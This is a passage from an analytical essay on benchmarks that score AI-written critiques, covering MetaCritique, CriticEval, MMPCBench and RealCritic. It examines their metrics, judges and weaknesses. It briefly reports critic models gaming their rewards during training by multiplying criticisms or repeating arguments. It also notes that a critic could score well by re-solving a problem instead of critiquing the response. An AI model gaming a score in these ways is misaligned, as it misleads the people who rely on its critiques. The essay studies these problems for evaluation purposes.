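Suppose a fourth critic, D, writes, "The answer is wrong. At 7.20 for twelve, each pen would cost 60 cents." Both claims are true, and the second shows the mistake. But B, the reference, doesn't mention 60 cents, so D covers only one of the reference's three claims and scores 0.50, the same as the vague critique C. A lenient judge might decide D implies that 7.20 isn't the price, which would raise D's recall to 2/3 and its F1 to 0.80. The score of a good critique therefore depends on how the reference is worded and how generously the judge reads the critique.

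Short critiques face a similar problem. GPT-4's reference critiques contain 7.02 claims on average, more than twice as many as the human-written critiques. On the gold labels, pooled over all critiques, people covered 48.7% of the reference claims and models covered 53.3%. Sun and colleagues infer that people miss more key information, but add that the human critiques may score lower because they are brief. The averages support brevity as the explanation. Human critiques covered about 3.4 reference claims with 3.3 claims of their own, while model-written critiques covered 3.7 with 8.1. Some of the reference claims that people missed may also have been padding. In the example about Kevin and Nick, one of the five reference claims is that the model should interpret the question correctly before answering.

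F1 scores don't show this difference in style. Averaged over critiques, human-written critiques had 85.4% precision and 51.0% recall, while model-written ones had 71.1% and 54.4%. Their F1 scores were almost identical, at 58.24 and 58.20. The 14-point gap in precision would matter a good deal to someone choosing a critic to help a busy reviewer.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that recall is unsuitable for creative tasks. A poem or a story can be improved in many ways, and nobody can collect all the valid suggestions in one reference. The same applies to other long works with many possible faults. *Beyond Rating* (2026), which evaluates model-written peer reviews of scientific papers, deals with this by using several references. It measures recall against each human reviewer separately and keeps the best result, so a model can score well by agreeing closely with one expert. Precision is the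 share of the model's points that match at least one reviewer's. This method penalizes a critic with unusual priorities less than a single reference would, but a sound point that no reviewer made still lowers the critic's precision.

### Every claim counts the same

The critique that approved Kevin as the answer scored reasonably well because its worst mistake was one claim in seven. MetaCritique has no way to mark a claim as decisive. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured the same weakness in methods that check the facts in ordinary answers. They collected answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model remove or falsify the most important fact in each answer, changing as little else as possible. An answer to "How many planets are there?" might still list all the planets but say there are nine. On a standard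 precision measure, the answers with the key fact missing scored about the same as the originals, and those with the key fact wrong scored only about 5 to 7% lower.

Wanner and colleagues propose labelling each claim as vital, somewhat important or less important, then computing precision and recall on the vital claims alone. They also flag any answer with a vital claim that is wrong or missing. For the pens problem, the vital claim in the reference is surely that 7.20 is the discount and not the price. Vital recall would then be 1 for B and 0 for A and C. A language model still assigns the labels, though, so a critique's score would depend on which claims the model labels vital.

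Weighting all claims equally also rewards padding. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that gets perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times, and it proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique. A critic could pad a critique in MetaCritique too. If critique A added eight true but useless remarks, such as that Ann pays with $50, its precision would rise from 1/2 to 9/10 and its F1 from 0.40 to 0.49, close to C's. Recall limits this gain, since padding could not lift A's F1 above 0.50 while A covers only one reference claim in three. To raise recall, the critic would have to list more possible faults in case some are in the reference, and any false ones could lower precision.

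### Key arguments in human critiques

More recent work still matches claims but uses human critiques as the references. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang et al., January 2026) uses such a score to train reward models that choose between two responses. The human critiques come from HelpSteer3, a collection of expert preferences with written reasons.

GPT-5 mini compares the critique being scored with the human reference critique, considering only key arguments, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. If the human found a fatal error, such as a harmful statement or a critical factual mistake, that error becomes the only argument in the reference. Two arguments match only if they have the same meaning and take the same stance towards the same response, and each argument in the critique being scored can match only once. The score is the F1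 of these matches.

This partly fixes the problem of equal weights. But precision is the share of the model's key arguments that match the human's, so a sound argument the human didn't make lowers it. During training, a critique counts as good only if its F1 is above 0.5, and the fatal-error rule makes this threshold strict. A critique that names the fatal error and makes one other key argument has a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67, so it passes. If it makes two other key arguments, its precision drops to 1/3 and its F1 to exactly 0.5, so it fails even if both are correct.

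Wang and colleagues chose the method based on their test on 49 hand-labelled critiques. This is a better test than comparing MetaCritique with its gold scores, because the labels are direct judgements of whether a critique is correct and don't come from counting matches. Restricting the comparison to key arguments raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 78% to 86%, a difference of four critiques, but slightly lowered GPT-4o mini's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was highest with recall over all the arguments, at 94%, but that was only one critique ahead of its best result with key arguments.

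The test's sample may also have consisted mostly of flawed critiques. GPT-4o mini was right only 27% of the time when judging critiques directly, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, and it may have approved nearly all of them. If it approved every one, then 73% of the sample was flawed, and a judge that rejected every critique would be right 73% of the time. That is as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro's direct judgement and GPT-4o mini's matching with key arguments, though the results of 86% and above would still be better.

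### Similarity to people as a training signal

In training, a reward model receives a reward of 0 for choosing the wrong response, 1 for choosing the right one, and a bonus if its critique also passes the similarity test. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the bonus for the rest. They kept updating the second model as the reward model's critiques changed, because its predictions otherwise became less accurate.

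The bonus improved a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all seven test sets. The paper reports an average of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but the seven scores listed for the full method average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points instead of 3.2. It may not carry over to other models, because *EnGRICH* repeated the experiment on two others and found a gain of 0.3 points on one and a loss of 0.2 on the other.

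The critiques themselves changed more. On HelpSteer3's validation set, the model trained with the bonus used 4,436 different verbs and adjectives, compared with 1,633 for the model trained without it. Words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer. Gemini 2.5 Pro then edited responses using each model's critiques, and was told to change only what the critique called for. On the programming test HumanEval+, 87.2% of the edited responses were correct with the bonus-trained critic and 82.3% with the critic trained without the bonus. On a set of maths problems, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%.

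Training also revealed ways to raise the score without writing better critiques. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the model learned to make more and more criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its accuracy on the test sets. Rewarding F1 worked for longer, but in long training runs the model began to repeat the same argument. Only distinct arguments are supposed to count, so presumably GPT-5 mini, the predictor of the bonus, or both were giving credit for repetition. The researchers added a check to the scoring prompt that gives zero to any critique that repeats itself. These problems are less likely when nobody trains on a benchmark's scores, but developers who tune a critic to do well on the benchmark could still run into them.

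Another team at Alibaba made the matching stricter. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 split the human-written reasons in HelpSteer3 into separate points and drop generic remarks. They kept the cases with three to seven points. The model being tested lists a fixed number of reasons, for example five, so it can't raise its score by writing more. Each of its reasons can match only one human point, so a broad complaint can't earn credit several times. The score is recall, with partial credit for partial matches.

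In one example, the task was to write advertisements, in under 100 characters, for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response, as the human expert had. o3-mini's critique cited that response's emoji and labels as strengths and matched none of the expert's four points. o3's critique cited the first response's failure to name the product or stay within the length limit, and matched three. Over the whole benchmark, the best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the human points. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one expert's points a second expert would have made.

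Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that rewarding only correct choices made the reasons less like people's. The share of human points recovered fell from 25.1% to 21.1% after training, but rose to 37.2% when the reward included the match with human reasons. Much of that gain is to be expected from training on the measure itself with reasons from the same collection. On creative writing, where different people had written the points, the same training raised the share only from 23.9% to 25.3%.

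## Scoring against a human-checked reference: CriticEval

MetaCritique relies on a reference critique that GPT-4 writes and nobody corrects. Lan and colleagues, at Beijing Institute of Technology and Shanghai AI Laboratory, had people revise the references first. GPT-4 then reads a critique beside the revised reference and marks it as a whole, from 1 to 10, without splitting it into claims. Their benchmark, CriticEval, also scores critics in several ways that need no model judge. (The benchmark's project page uses its original name, CriticBench, so there have been three benchmarks with that name.)

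### Nine tasks and four levels of quality

Five of the tasks cover language: translation, summarisation, question answering, general chat and harmlessness (replying safely to harmful requests). Two are maths tasks, one with solutions written in words and the other with solutions written as short programs. The remaining two are code tasks, which differ in whether the critic sees the result of running the program. Each task has about 100 inputs from the test sets of existing benchmarks. For maths and code, the researchers kept only questions that some models with 70 billion parameters got wrong, because easy questions produce few flawed responses.

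Models of many sizes, from InternLM-7B to GPT-4, wrote the responses. GPT-4 rated each one from 1 to 7, and people reviewed and adjusted the ratings. For each input, the researchers then picked a low-, a medium- and a high-quality response. They also had GPT-4 produce a correct response. For maths and code, it worked from the known solution. For other tasks, it revised an answer several times and the researchers kept the last version, so the "correct" label is less reliable for a task like translation than for maths.

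GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference critiques. It had trouble with maths and code, so the researchers gave it the right answers for those tasks. Several annotators then reviewed each draft, looked up facts online and deleted any direct mention of the supplied answers. A supervisor combined their work, and the researchers inspected a 5% sample and sent work back if it contained too many errors.

Lan and colleagues started from GPT-4 drafts for two reasons. In a trial, people who wrote critiques from scratch overlooked some obvious or serious problems. Cost was the second reason, since the benchmark's 3,608 written critiques would have cost $28,864 at the $8 each that an earlier project paid. The annotators revised 25% of the drafts that criticise a single response, 35% of those that compare two, and 48% of the corrected responses. If these rates mean the share of drafts that people changed,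 about three quarters of the single-response references are GPT-4 drafts that people approved unchanged.

### Two kinds of score

CriticEval tests four abilities, called dimensions. Each has an "objective" score, which needs no model judge. Three also have a "subjective" score, which GPT-4 assigns.

| Dimension | What the model does | Objective score | Subjective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Criticises a response and rates it | Rank correlation between its ratings and people's | GPT-4's mark |
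| Comparison | Says which of two responses is better, and why | Share of pairs it gets right in both orders | GPT-4's mark |
| Correction | Revises a response after reading feedback | Pass rate, for maths and code | GPT-4's mark, for language tasks |
| Meta-feedback | Rates a critique, with the reference beside it | Rank correlation between its ratings and people's | None |

The objective score for feedback ignores the text of the critique and compares only the ratings, so it works much like a verdict on a seven-point scale. The score is a correlation, and calculating it over all responses mixes easy distinctions with hard ones. GPT-4 scores 63.54 (on a scale from −100 to 100) over all responses, but 53.64 among low-quality responses, 61.82 among medium-quality ones, 49.98 among high-quality ones and 16.84 among correct ones. Some of the overall figure therefore comes from telling bad responses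 from good ones rather than from judging fine differences.

The comparison score guards against a common bias in which a model prefers a response because of its position. A critic that always picks the first response scores zero. In the prompt for translations, the critic can also answer that neither response is significantly better, so a critic guessing at random among the three options would be right twice in a row about 11% of the time. Qwen-7B scored 5.33%, which suggests that it mostly chose by position or declined to choose.

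To compute the overall objective score, CriticEval converts each correlation ρ to a scale from 0 to 100 with (ρ + 100)/2 and averages the scores for the four dimensions. A model whose ratings are uncorrelated with people's therefore gets 50 each for feedback and meta-feedback, which adds 25 points to its overall score. Those 25 points make up most of Llama2-7B's overall score of 34.89.

For the subjective score, GPT-4 explains its reasoning and then gives a mark, with the reference fixed at 8. The prompt allows a mark above 8 for a critique better than the reference. Marking the critique as a whole helps with a problem in MetaCritique, where critique D of the pens problem ("each pen would cost 60 cents") lost recall because the reference explained the error differently. Here, the judge can recognize that D is as good as B and give it an 8.

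In one example, a user asks for music from the 1920s and the response suggests "In the Mood", which Glenn Miller recorded in 1939. The reference critique gives the date, but Qwen-72B's critique accepts the song and asks for more background on it. GPT-4 gives Qwen-72B's critique a 2. In another example, one Chinese translation turns a clarinet into a flute and a second turns it into a trombone. A critic rightly prefers the first translation but says that "flute" is correct, and its critique gets a 4. The objective score would count this preference as correct if the critic chose the same translation again with the order of the two reversed.

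### Whose feedback the correction score uses

The models in the main results appear to have read the human-checked feedback before correcting responses, though CriticEval doesn't state this there. A second experiment compared corrections made with feedback from different sources. With the human-checked feedback, InternLM2-20B passed 50.50% of the maths and code items and scored 7.48 on the language tasks, while Llama2-70B scored 42.34% and 7.11. All four figures match the models' correction scores in the main results.

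The averages over models show the same pattern. Lan and colleagues report an average of 7.12 for corrections made with human-checked feedback, and they give the same figure when comparing correction with the other dimensions. One appendix table gives Llama2-70B a pass rate of 6.67% instead of 42.34%, so its figures are doubtful, but InternLM2-20B's correction scores are consistent throughout.

The main correction scores therefore measure how well a model corrects a response when given a checked critique. They don't reflect the quality of the model's own critiques, although its pass rate can fall sharply when it has to use those instead (to 10.33% for InternLM2-20B). Supplying a checked critique also makes correction easier, which undermines the researchers' conclusion that correction is the easiest dimension.

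CriticEval's overall subjective score includes scores besides feedback and comparison, which make the critics look more alike. GPT-4 scores 7.81 overall and Llama2-70B scores 5.06, a gap of 2.75. The average of feedback and comparison alone is 7.87 for GPT-4 and 4.04 for Llama2-70B, a gap of 3.83. The feedback and comparison scores are therefore more useful than the overall score for choosing a critic.

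### How well GPT-4's marks agree with people's

Lan and colleagues tested a model judge by comparing its ratings of critiques with those of three people. The critiques came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller models trained as critics. The figures are rank correlations multiplied by 100, and those for feedback come from the benchmark's development set.

| What the judge rates | GPT-4 with the reference | GPT-4 without it | People with one another |
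|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 66.18 | 47.26 | 79.03 |
| Corrections | 82.10 | – | 87.04 |
| Comparisons | 70.27 | – | 76.55 |

The reference clearly helps GPT-4. The development set has 564 such critiques, so a 19-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Two weaker judges, Qwen-1.5-72B and Claude-instant-1, gained about 17 points each. GPT-3.5 gained only one point, reaching 17.28, so it seems unable to make much use of the reference.

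CriticEval illustrates the difference with a request for a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish. The response repeatedly lists onions, carrots, cabbage and other ingredients. The critique being scored says only, "The recipe for Koldskål is not provided." Without the reference, GPT-4 calls this critique succinct and gives it an 8. With a reference that covers the wrong ingredients, the repetition and the missing instructions, it gives a 2. An 8 is far too high for a critique with no advice, but a 2 seems low for one that correctly names the main fault. The reference makes the judge stricter about what a critique leaves out, and a long reference gives it more omissions to find.

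These are better tests than MetaCritique's comparison with its gold scores, because people rated whole critiques instead of relabeling a list of claims that GPT-4 had written. The human ratings may still rest on some of the same assumptions as GPT-4's, because the raters followed the same protocol for corrections and comparisons. If that protocol included the reference, a bad reference could have skewed both sets of ratings in the same way.

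People's ratings can also be wrong. In one item, a user asks how to detail a car, which means to clean it thoroughly. The response explains how to take the car apart, including the engine and suspension. GPT-3.5's critique praises it as a comprehensive guide and suggests adding cleaning products. The three human raters gave this critique 6, 5 and 4. A judge that correctly rated the critique as useless would have agreed less with these raters.

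### Harder responses and common failures

Better responses should be harder to criticise because their errors are harder to find. Annotators sorted the errors into three kinds. Obvious errors, such as a slip in arithmetic, are easy to find and fix. Complex errors, such as a faulty chain of reasoning, are hard to fix. Subtle errors, such as a slight misreading of the question, are hard to find. The table gives the share of each kind and the scores for feedback.

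| Response | Obvious | Complex | Subtle | Average mark | GPT-4's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 74.68% | 16.46% | 8.86% | 5.14 | 8.39 |
| Medium quality | 29.48% | 45.51% | 25.00% | 4.76 | 8.08 |
| High quality | 20.42% | 31.69% | 47.89% | 4.66 | 7.86 |
| Correct | – | – | – | – | 6.07 |

Subtle errors make up over five times as large a share of all errors in high-quality responses as in low-quality ones, yet the critics' average mark is only half a point lower on the high-quality responses. Most critics were already doing badly on the low-quality responses, so their marks had less room to fall.

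The drop for correct responses is much larger. GPT-4 falls to 6.07, and four other critics score higher than that. Some weak critics improve instead, such as Vicuna-33B, which goes from 3.37 on low-quality responses to 4.79 on correct ones. This is plausibly because weak critics tend to praise whatever they read, which suits a correct response, while GPT-4 looks for faults and sometimes invents them.

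Lan and colleagues also classified the failures in critiques. In feedback, the most common failures were missing an error and giving poor suggestions or none. In comparisons, critics most often failed to analyse the difference between the two responses. The most common problem in corrections was milder: the revision improved the response but fell short of the reference. Critiques with omissions or false statements usually received the lowest scores.

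The researchers compared GPT-4's failures with those of people who wrote critiques without a draft. These are the shares for feedback:

| Failure | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Misses errors | 17.99% | 21.18% |
| Gives poor suggestions or none | 18.71% | 24.48% |
| Calls something correct an error | 16.37% | 11.36% |
| Contains other mistakes | 15.83% | 15.27% |
| Is correct but too complex | 10.07% | 9.06% |
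| Is wordy, repetitive or irrelevant | 14.93% | 12.13% |
| Other | 6.12% | 6.52% |

CriticEval infers that people make significantly fewer mistakes than GPT-4 but leave more out. The table can't quite show that, because each column adds up to 100%, so it gives the mix of failures rather than how often each occurs per critique. If people failed twice as often overall, they would wrongly flag errors more often than GPT-4 does, despite their lower percentage for that failure.

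### GPT-4 as author, judge and contestant

In CriticEval, GPT-4 drafts the reference critiques, scores the critiques being tested and ranks first in the results, so the benchmark may favour it. Human revision of the references reduces this risk. If annotators notice that a draft reports an error that doesn't exist, they can delete it, and in maths and code they can check the draft against a correct answer. A critic that repeats GPT-4's mistake should then lose marks, whereas under MetaCritique it could gain them.

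Revision is less likely to fix what a draft omits. Someone who reads a fluent critique that lists four faults may not look for a fifth, or ask whether all four are worth mentioning. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's drafts inevitably influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks such as chat.

Some plain mistakes also remain in the references. One sample reference, for a question about how to make escargot (cooked snails), contradicts itself, so a critic can't sensibly agree with all of it. It says that the user was not asking how to prepare or cook the snails, then faults the response for not explaining how to prepare and cook them.

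Revision also doesn't remove any bias in the judge. GPT-4 might favour critiques that resemble its own, and the reliability tests are poorly suited to detecting this. For corrections and comparisons, people and GPT-4 rated the work of five models, none of which was GPT-4. The feedback test did include GPT-4's critiques, but a rank correlation can easily miss favouritism towards a critic that people also rate highly. Suppose people give every GPT-4 critique an 8 and every other critique a 4. A judge that gives GPT-4's critiques a 9 and the others a 4 has a perfect rank correlation with the human ratings but overrates GPT-4 by a point. Publishing each critic's average human and GPT-4 ratings would be more informative.

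The scores by task give a little more evidence on whether the judge favours GPT-4, and it is mixed. On the five language tasks, GPT-4's feedback averages 8.09, slightly above the 8 for the revised references, which could suggest favouritism, but GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, averages 8.15. GPT-4's lead in feedback comes from maths and code, where it scores 7.53 to GLM-4's 6.67 and where the references are easiest to verify. For corrections on the language tasks, GLM-4 (8.10) and Qwen-Max (8.21) both beat GPT-4 (7.69). If the judge does favour GPT-4, the effect isn't strong enough to put GPT-4 first everywhere.

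People were slightly better than GPT-4 at judging the responses, but their written critiques got much lower marks. Human critiques averaged 5.61 for feedback, against GPT-4's 7.84, and 5.22 for comparisons, against 7.89. On the objective scores, people had a correlation of 67.69 for feedback, against GPT-4's 63.54, and got 60.67% of comparisons right, against 57.33%.

The researchers attribute this to brief, general comments and a lack of specialist knowledge, and they note that these annotators don't represent the best that people can do. They may be right, but a judge that compares brief human critiques with detailed references drafted by GPT-4 would produce the same pattern even if the brief critiques named the most important faults. Lan and colleagues found almost no relation between the average length of a model's critiques and its average mark, which is evidence against a simple preference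 for length. That evidence is limited because models may also differ in many ways besides length. A direct test would have the judge mark a full and a shortened critique of the same response, both naming the main fault.

### A panel instead of one judge

Using several judges can reduce the influence of any single model's preferences. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three: GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It tests critiques of flawed inputs, not of responses. For example, a user might ask about the anatomy of the skull but attach a geometric diagram, and a good model should point out the mismatch without being told to look for errors. The judges decide by majority vote whether the model pointed out the flaw. If it did, they score its diagnosis and its remedy from 0 to 2, and the diagnosis score is the average of the three judges' scores.

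To check the panel, three graduate annotators labelled 180 samples covering every type of flaw. Li and colleagues report agreement as κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With two equally common labels, for instance, chance agreement is 50%, so 88% observed agreement gives a κ of 0.76.

| What the judges assess | People with one another (κ) | Panel with the human majority (κ) | Panel's accuracy |
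|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of the flaw | 0.79 | 0.77 | 88% |
| Diagnosis | 0.75 | 0.71 | 75% |
| Remedy | 0.72 | 0.67 | 73% |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.71 | 78% |

The panel agrees with people nearly as well as they agree with one another. It is most accurate at deciding whether a model objected at all, the part closest to a verdict. For diagnosis and remedy, where the content of the critique matters, it disagrees with the human majority about a quarter of the time. With 180 samples, these accuracies are uncertain by at least five or six points. κ also can't be compared directly with the correlations for CriticEval, which measure agreement on order rather than on exact labels.

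Li and colleagues also checked whether judges favour models from their own company, which is the check missing from CriticEval. These are the average marks for diagnosis, rounded to two decimal places:

| Model that wrote the critique | GPT judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.72 | 1.87 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.68 | 1.83 | 1.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.62 | 1.77 | 1.47 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.57 | 1.71 | 1.20 |
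| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.55 | 1.82 | 1.54 |

The researchers point out that the GPT models and Claude got their highest marks from the Gemini judge, not from the judge from their own family. This is weak evidence against favouritism, because the Gemini judge gave every model its highest marks. The order in which each judge ranked the models is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes last of the six with the GPT judge, third with the Gemini judge and second with the Claude judge. This could be mild favouritism, or the judges may apply different standards, and one Claude model is too few to tell. Either way, the final ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.969) when the researchers left out the judge from each model's own family.

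A good panel also can't correct a one-sided set of test items. The main MMPCBench score uses only flawed inputs, so it doesn't penalize a model that objects to everything. Li and colleagues therefore also ran seven of the models on 639 valid inputs, each paired with a flawed version. Qwen3-VL-235B, which leads the main ranking, caught 58.8% of the flaws but objected to 18.8% of the valid inputs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 39.6% and objected to 1.56%. Qwen still has the higher F1 of verdict precision and recall (66.3 to 56.1), but someone who has to read every objection might well prefer Claude.

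## Scoring the correction that follows: RealCritic

In RealCritic (Tang et al., January 2025), the critic writes a critique and a corrected solution in one output, and the critique counts as good if the corrected answer matches the answer key. Unlike MetaCritique and CriticEval, RealCritic doesn't need a reference critique or a model to judge other critiques against it. Critique D of the pens problem ("each pen would cost 60 cents"), which lost marks under MetaCritique, would lose none here as long as the critic went on to write 21.20.

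### The score and its three versions

The score is the share of problems for which the corrected answer is right. If there are N problems, aᵢ is the answer in the key for problem i, and âᵢ is the final answer of the critic's corrected solution, then

score = (1/N) × Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Nothing in the formula refers to the text of the critique, or even to its verdict.

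The benchmark has three versions, which differ in whose response the critic reads:

- In cross-critique, every critic reads the same stored responses by other models. About half are correct, so a critic that copied each response unchanged would score about 50%.
- In self-critique, the model first solves the problems and then critiques its own solutions. The score to beat is the one it had before the critique.
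- In iterative critique, the model critiques the solution it has just corrected, corrects it again, and repeats this for several rounds.

RealCritic counts a critique of a wrong response only if the new answer improves on the original. If the response is already right, the critic gets full credit for leaving the answer alone. The Decoder's news report on the benchmark, *Most AI models fail at self-criticism, but OpenAI's o1-mini keeps getting better*, describes the first rule as if it applied to every response.

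### Convincing mistakes and clumsy successes

The 2,093 items come from eight existing tests. Five are maths tests with free-form answers, ranging from school word problems to olympiad questions: GSM8K, MATH, College Math, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The other three are multiple-choice science tests: ARC-Challenge (school-level, and unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), MMLU-STEM (a range of technical subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level).

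Tang and colleagues took each wrong solution from the strongest model that got the problem wrong, and each correct solution from the weakest model that got it right. This makes both halves of the set harder, because a strong model's mistakes tend to be harder to spot and a weak model's correct solution is more likely to look doubtful. It also stops a critic from doing well by accepting whatever reads like the work of a good model, since that critic would accept polished mistakes and reject clumsy but correct solutions. Rejecting polished solutions could in principle raise a critic's score somewhat without better judgment, but the critic would need information about how the set was built to adopt that strategy.

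### What the models scored

The researchers tested o1-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, and several models without such training, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5. All were released in 2024.

In cross-critique, o1-mini scored 65.6%, Qwen2.5-72B 57.2% and GPT-4o 55.1%. GPT-4o scored only about five points above a critic that copies its input. In self-critique, o1-mini was the only model to improve on its first answers, by an average of 3.3 points over the eight tests. The others lost between 1.8 and 5.1 points.

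According to The Decoder, most models levelled off or got worse after the first round. But Qwen2.5-72B improved steadily, and o1-mini improved for three rounds before stopping at about 67%, only slightly above the 65.6% it reached with a single cross-critique.

No scores for newer frontier models seem to have been published. The later results that exist come from the benchmark's own creators. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B on critiques that it had written itself with a correct solution in view, and kept only critiques whose corrections the model then judged to be right. They call the method SCRIT. They tested the trained model, the original Qwen and o1-mini on the mixed set, on a second set in which every response is wrong, and on Qwen's own solutions:

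| Critic | All responses wrong | About half wrong | Qwen's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.7 | 57.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with SCRIT | 50.0 | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| o1-mini | 51.6 | 65.7 | 65.8 |

On the mixed set, the scores of Qwen and o1-mini are within half a point of the earlier ones, which suggests that the benchmark is stable. In the last column, SCRIT raised the score on Qwen's own solutions from 61.7 to 62.9. The paper counts this as an improvement, but Qwen scored 64.0 in the original study when it solved the problems without any critique. If the solutions are the same ones, the trained critic still lowers their score slightly, and only o1-mini raises it, by about two points.

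### Repairs, damage and the starting point

A single score hides two opposite effects. Let s be the share of responses that are right at the start, r the repair rate and d the damage rate. After the critique and correction,

score = s(1 − d) + (1 − s)r.

When every response is wrong, s is 0 and the score is the repair rate. The first column of the table above therefore gives repair rates of about 40% for Qwen, 50% for the SCRIT-trained version and 52% for o1-mini.

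The damage rates can be calculated from the second column if the wrong responses in the two sets are about equally hard. With s at one half, d = 1 + r − 2 × score, which gives about 24% for Qwen, 26% for the trained version and 20% for o1-mini. These estimates are rough, but all three critics appear to spoil a high share of right answers, at least one in five. SCRIT's gain also appears to have come entirely from repairing more wrong answers, since the trained model seems no better than before at leaving correct ones alone.

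The formula also helps explain why self-critique looks so much worse than cross-critique. A critic breaks even when the answers it repairs equal those it damages, or

r/d = s/(1 − s).

In cross-critique, where s is about 0.5, any critic with a higher repair rate than damage rate will raise the score. Qwen's own solutions are right 64% of the time, so when it critiques them, its repair rate must be nearly 1.8 times its damage rate to keep the score from falling. With a repair rate of 39.7% and a damage rate of 24.3%, Qwen would gain almost eight points on a set that is half right. On a set that is 64% right, the same rates would lower the score by over a point, to about 62.7. Qwen's actual score on its own solutions was 61.7.

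So most of the difference between the two settings could come from the starting point. The Decoder's summary, that models did better when critiquing each other's work, is true of the scores, but the scores don't show that models are especially bad at noticing their own mistakes. Testing that would require comparing critiques of a model's own responses with critiques of other models' responses, where both sets have the same share of errors and are about equally difficult.

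Published repair figures need a similar check because their denominators can differ. Tang and colleagues report that 25.85% of o1-mini's answers on ARC-Challenge went from wrong to right after self-critique. This appears to be a share of all the answers, or 68 out of 263. The model started with 84 wrong answers, so its repair rate by the formula was about 81%. The net gain was 19.4 points, or 51 answers, so the model also changed 17 of its 179 right answers to wrong ones, a damage rate of 9.5%.

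### Solving the problem afresh

The main objection to RealCritic is that a critic can ignore the response, solve the problem from scratch and submit its own answer as the correction. The benchmark would then measure how well a model solves problems rather than the quality of its critiques.

For example, a critic might write critique A of the pens problem, which wrongly blames the multiplication, then start again, find that the pens cost 28.80 and answer 21.20. RealCritic would give it full marks, the same as for B. A critic that wrote B, the best of the three critiques, but then made a mistake subtracting from 50 would get no marks.

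A critic can also object to a sound step in a correct response without losing points, as long as its correction reaches the same answer. A person reading the critique would still have to work out that the objection was mistaken.

Tang and colleagues anticipated the objection. They instruct the critic to critique the given response before presenting a corrected solution, with the final answer in a box. They also describe a post-check of whether the critic followed these instructions. In their sample, 98 of 100 critiques did, so the researchers left the check optional.

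The sample is good evidence that critics rarely skip the critique, but much weaker evidence that their corrections depend on it, because the critic that wrote A and then started again would also have followed the instructions. o1-mini also reasons before producing its visible output, and OpenAI doesn't show users that reasoning in full. The model could solve the problem first, compare its answer with the response's and write the critique last, and the output would look the same.

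Something similar happened during SCRIT's development, when the researchers gave Qwen a correct solution to compare with. Some of its critiques approved every intermediate step, then declared the last one wrong because the answers differed. Such a critique has the right verdict and may include a right correction, but it doesn't diagnose the error. A critic that had worked out the correct solution itself, rather than being given it, would be in much the same position.

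### Critique compared with direct solving

Comparing the correction scores with those for direct solving, where the models saw only the problem, can test how much of the correction scores could come from re-solving. The two settings seem to use the same problems.

| Model | Solving directly | Cross-critique | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 57.2 | −6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 55.1 | −3.5 |
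| o1-mini | 59.3 | 65.6 | +6.3 |

If Qwen had ignored every response and solved every problem afresh, it should have scored about 64. It scored 57.2, so the responses influenced it at least some of the time, and on balance they made it worse, although half of them contained the right answer. GPT-4o shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

This answers one version of the objection, that the scores are simply problem-solving scores under another name. A more awkward version remains, because Qwen would have gained almost seven points by ignoring the work it was supposed to criticise, and would have come within two points of o1-mini. A developer who tuned a model for RealCritic might therefore end up teaching it to solve problems and pay less attention to responses.

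The averages also combine two quite different results. On the five maths tests, Qwen averaged 61.5 when solving directly and 60.9 in cross-critique, while GPT-4o averaged 56.5 and 58.3. Subtracting these from the overall averages, with equal weight for each test, gives approximate figures for the three multiple-choice tests:

| Model | Maths, direct | Maths, cross-critique | Multiple choice, direct | Multiple choice, cross-critique |
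|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.5 | 60.9 | about 68 | about 51 |
| GPT-4o | 56.5 | 58.3 | about 62 | about 50 |

On maths, the scores are close to what re-solving would produce. The models may have re-solved the problems, but a mixture of real repairs and damage could give the same total. On multiple choice, both models did about as well as a critic that copies its input, and much worse than they did alone.

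One explanation is that the models accept a convincing argument for the wrong option. On the set where every response is wrong, Qwen got only 16.3% of the GPQA items and 27.4% of the MMLU-STEM items right. Rejecting every response and guessing among the other three options would have given about 33%. Tang and colleagues call the habit of approving flawed work "rubber-stamping".

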